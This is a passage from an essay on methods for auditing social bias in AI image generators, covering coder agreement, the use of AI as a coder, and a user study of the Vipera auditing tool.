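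These checks can expose careless work, but they are less likely to catch a careful researcher's honest mistakes. Readers of the paper who can see the images may disagree with a theme, but they can't tell from the paper whether most people would too.

Much of the conflict goes away if researchers defend their interpretations by argument and check their counts for agreement between coders. The name "warm female persona" is an interpretation, so the researchers can argue for it. But the statement that 49.3% of DALL-E 3's men looked "focused" and 22.4% "neutral" is a measurement, and another coder might draw the line elsewhere. The paper reports neither an agreement figure nor how many people did the coding, so readers can't tell how reliable those percentages are.

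### When AI suggests what to look for

The two traditions also differ on whether to use AI in the analysis. Karhu and colleagues report that 419 qualitative researchers, including Braun and Clarke, have rejected generative AI for Big-Q work, partly because they believe it can't make meaning. Karhu and colleagues accept AI as an additional coder in small-q research, where people can measure its agreement with a human. They also suggest that several AI models could replace the human if the models agree closely enough with one another. That goes too far for pictures of social groups, because models can share stereotypes.

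Some tools leave the judgement to people and use AI to suggest what they might examine. *Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that displays the contents of a set of pictures as a tree of objects, such as "doctor", and their attributes, such as "gender". An AI model compares two pictures and proposes a new criterion, such as whether the doctor has a stethoscope. If the auditor accepts it, another model labels every picture and the tool charts the results.

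Huang and colleagues tested four versions of a tool by having 24 people (20 students and four experts) audit Stable Diffusion XL. AI wrote 87.2% of the criteria in the version with AI suggestions but no tree, and 78.4% in the full version. With suggestions, people examined more prompts, pictures and criteria. One participant noticed only with the full version that every picture showed its subject from the front.

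However, they bookmarked fewer charts or pictures per prompt in the two versions with AI suggestions (0.9 and 0.8) than in the version without them (1.2). This could mean that the suggestions led to fewer insights, but everyone used the plain version first and the full version last, so they may already have saved the obvious findings.

The labels caused a clearer problem. Many participants noticed that the AI had labelled pictures wrongly, but only about half tried to correct it, and many ended up trusting the wrong results. One expert said if he had begun with the AI's guidance, he would probably have relied on it and missed what he learned from examining the pictures himself.

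Checking more criteria also produces more patterns by chance. If an auditor checks 40 features instead of 20, the chance that at least one appears in all of four pictures rises from 72% to 92%. Auditors who use such a tool can look at the pictures and write down their own criteria before they open the suggestions. They can then check the AI's labels by hand on a random sample, and generate new pictures to test any pattern the tool helped them find.
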